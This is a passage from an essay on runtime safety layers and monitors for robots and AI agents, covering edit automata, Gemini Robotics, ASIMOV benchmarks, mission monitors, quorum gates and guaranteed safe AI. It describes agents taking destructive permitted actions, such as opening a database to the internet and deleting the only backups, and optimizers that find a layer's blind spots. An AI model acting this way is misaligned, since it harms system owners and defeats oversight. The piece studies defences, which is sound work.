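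The method also works only if doing nothing counts as obeying the rule, so it could not enforce a rule that a parcel must be delivered. Some actions also cannot be delayed. A monitor cannot hold back an email until it has checked what the program does with the reply, because there is no reply until the email is sent. Nearly all robot movements are like this, because the planner needs the result of one movement to choose the next. Edit automata are therefore more useful for payments and file deletions than for robot arms. A safety filter, which replaces a command immediately, gains much less from being able to edit, since Schneider notes that substituting an acceptable step is not materially different from halting.

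### Controllers that work close to the edge

An optimizing controller may test the layer more severely than a poor one. If a robot's destination lies on the far side of a forbidden area, the shortest permitted route runs along the area's edge. A good planner will take this route on every trip, while a bad one may come near the edge only occasionally.

Suppose the layer dangerously misjudges the edge in one out of every 10,000 encounters. If a careless planner reaches the edge once in 100 trips, the robot has an accident about once in a million trips. If an efficient planner cuts ten corners per trip and reaches the edge each time, the robot has an accident about once in 1,000 trips with the same layer.

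Searching makes this worse when the errors have fixed locations, such as a stretch of floor where the layer's map fails to show a drop. Suppose one route in 1,000 crosses such a place, which makes it shorter than the routes that don't. A planner that picks a route at random crosses one of these places on 0.1 percent of trips. A planner that compares 1,000 independent routes and picks the shortest has a 63 percent chance of crossing one, even if it has no harmful objective and no information about the layer.

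None of this contradicts the invariance theorem. If the recoverable set is correct and the sensors are accurate, a robot at the edge is as safe as one in the middle of the room. A more capable controller reduces safety only where another premise is already slightly false, which is common on real machines.

The experimental evidence is indirect, because neither experiment compared a strong optimizer with a weak one under the same layer. Phan and colleagues' pendulum networks came to rely on their fallback, and the Koopman filters' error margin was more reliable with some controllers than with others. Until someone makes that comparison, it seems sensible to penalize controllers for triggering the layer, as Phan and colleagues did, and to remeasure the layer's errors whenever the controller improves.

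### Robots that judge meaning

Google DeepMind combines two kinds of safeguard in its Gemini Robotics models, which let robots follow spoken or written instructions. Developers can connect the reasoning model to low-level controllers that avoid collisions, limit contact forces and keep the robot stable (Google DeepMind, 2025). The model handles what the company calls semantic safety, which *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes as the "innumerable" commonsense constraints of working around people.

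The low-level controllers can be simple and provable, but the semantic check cannot. Its evidence comes from the ASIMOV benchmarks. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) measures semantic safety by how often the model agrees with people about whether an action is safe. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) tries to improve agreement by giving the model written rules, some of which are generated and amended automatically. Anyone can read these rules, but a large neural network still has to interpret them.

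ASIMOV-2.0 also tests whether models stay within the limits of a particular robot, such as how much force it may use. According to *ARC* (2026), every leading model of 2025 violated at least 30 percent of the constraints when it had to account for the robot's limits, physics and images together. A force limiter in the arm's controller would enforce the force limit far more reliably, so it makes little sense to rely on a model for a rule that a small layer can check.

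Newer models do better. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe requests from the model that moves the robot and asks for human help when unsure. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the reasoning model halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and lets it resume only once the area is clear. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, 2026) presents another model, released in November, as a further improvement in safety.

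A light curtain can already stop a robot when a person approaches, and its failure rate is known. In a separate test, ER 2's average error in finding when an event happened in a video was 0.96 seconds. If it detected people with a similar delay, someone walking at 1.6 m/s would come 1.5 m closer before the robot began to stop. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes an earlier version of this feature as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The page compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others may cover. This works only if the safeguards fail in different situations, and a model that both plans a task and judges its safety may make the same mistake in both roles.

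Tests of a model in conversation are also a poor guide to what it does with a robot. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) tested seven recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on five unsafe tasks with names such as "burner", "toaster" and "pour". All seven received the tasks as text and in a simulator, and six also controlled a real two-armed robot in 864 trials. The models' refusals in chat did not carry over to controlling a robot.

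Simulators can mislead too. *LEASH* (2026) reports that models worked smoothly in simulated scenes with people but struggled to balance the task with the needs of a real person nearby. The paper adds a safety layer that fits under almost any model. Such a layer can be independent of the model it guards, but if it has to judge meaning, it will be equally hard to prove that its judgments are right.

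### Checking whole missions

A car can drive perfectly safely to the wrong place. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, wrote such failures into a layer's rules. Their simulated car had to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and reach its goal on a limited fuel budget. The researchers then made the planner issue faulty commands, such as skipping a checkpoint, and ran each kind of safety layer 108 times:

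| Layer | Missions completed | Faults detected | Restricted-area violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Simplex layer for driving safety | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Mission monitor, current state only | 44% | 41% | 29% |
| Mission monitor that predicts ahead | 73% | 59% | 15% |

The Simplex layer detected none of these faults because none of its rules covered the mission. The monitor that checked only the current state detected many of them but did not save any more missions, since by then it was often too late. The predictive monitor simulated where each command would lead and rejected any that would make the mission impossible.

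This check is still fairly simple, taking 0.08 milliseconds per step compared with 12 for the Simplex layer. But it offers no proof, because it depends on predictions over a limited time, and it missed about two-fifths of the faults. It also worked only because the mission was a short list of places and a fuel limit. A mission such as "Drive my daughter to school and make sure she gets in safely" would be much harder to write down.

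### Gates on agents' changes to computer systems

AI agents that manage computer systems can do serious harm with commands they are authorized to give. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that tries to fix a database's connection problem by opening the database to the whole internet. Another agent tries to free up disk space by deleting a folder named "active", which contains the only usable backups. Each command is correctly formed, and the agent has permission to run it.

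Their remedy is a gate that no change can bypass. A panel of other AI models examines each proposed change and the agent's reasons for it, and each model signs its vote. The gate carries out the change only if the right models have voted, their signatures are valid and the votes meet a threshold that rises with the risk. In tests based on 500 scenarios, the share of unsafe changes that got through fell from 18.5 percent with a single model as judge to 0.3 percent with the panel.

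The gate is simple, and software can prove that it follows its rules, but there is no such proof for the models' judgment. He and Yu stress that models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, and therefore require a mixture of model families. This should reduce shared errors but not eliminate them, as in Knight and Leveson's experiment. A vote typically takes 1.5 to 4 seconds. That delay is acceptable for a database change, which the gate can hold back as an edit automaton would, but not for a car, which travels 120 m in four seconds at 30 m/s.

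Cruder rules would have stopped both agents. One rule could forbid any change that opens a database to the internet, and another could prevent backups from being deleted for 30 days. He and Yu are right that fixed rules cannot take context into account, but for rare, irreversible actions this may be an advantage. A backup that nobody can delete resembles a physical limit on a robot, since it stays in place whatever the agent and the panel decide. It seems best to protect the few irreplaceable things this way and use the panel for everything else.

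Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, keep learned models out of the final decision. Their company built the system for engineering and space operations. Learned models propose actions, a rules engine checks hard limits, and a validated physics calculation makes the final decision. They argue that a model's confidence in its own answer cannot replace an independent check, because it has the same blind spots as the answer. Their design suits questions that physics can settle, such as whether two satellites will collide. The physics software may be large, but engineers can validate it against measurements. No comparable calculation can determine whether an agent's email is defamatory.

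### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers hope to extend proofs from braking distances to AI systems in general. David Dalrymple and colleagues set out this program in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A guaranteed safe system has three components:

- a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states what must or must not happen
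- a verifier, which establishes that the system meets the specification according to the world model, either with certainty or with a stated probability

The layer that keeps a robot from falling down the stairs already fits this description. Its world model is the braking equation, its specification is that the robot never passes the edge, and its verifier is the invariance proof. The dispute is about how much further the approach can go.

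Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that formal verification will not do enough to guard against major threats from AI in the near term. Proofs work on systems of symbols with complete rules, and biology and chemistry have no such rules. Dickson doubts that, even with such rules, anyone could measure the starting conditions accurately enough for a proof to apply to the real world. Zheng and colleagues, who favor formal methods, also see severe problems in applying them directly to large AI models. They add that the link between sensor measurements and concepts such as "pedestrian" is often incomplete in open surroundings, and better perception alone cannot remove this uncertainty.

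Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism. Under their definition, the world model only has to cover the effects relevant to the specification, and it should preferably err on the side of caution where it is uncertain. The braking equation, for instance, can safely leave out the color of the carpet. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is optimistic about learning such models from experience, and cites work in which researchers could measure how far a learned model's simplifications departed from reality. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes the approach among its priorities but acknowledges that sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct".

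The same document also suggests turning part of what an AI system has learned into ordinary code that people can verify. It notes that a physicist could typically write down a method for steering a rocket but not the method by which they recognize their mother. Roughly the same distinction separates the harms a minimal layer can bound from those it cannot. Steering and braking have short descriptions, but there may be no short description of how to recognize that a patient is confused or that a bottle belongs to someone else.

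Assuming harm when in doubt keeps the guarantee true but can make the system useless. If the care robot's model classes every handover of pills as possibly harmful unless it is proven safe, the robot will rarely hand over any. The approach therefore depends on whether people can write specifications strict enough to prevent the harm but loose enough to permit the work. Engineers have done so for collisions and excessive force. For harms that depend on meaning, checking the barcode on the medicine bottle seems a more promising precedent than modeling the patient completely, because the check needs only one reliable record.

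Zheng and colleagues propose a similar compromise. They would prove the correctness of components and connections that are simple enough, require learned components to signal when their outputs are uncertain, and place a Simplex layer underneath. This would not provide a guarantee for the whole system, but it could be built with existing methods and would improve as more of the system could be proved correct.
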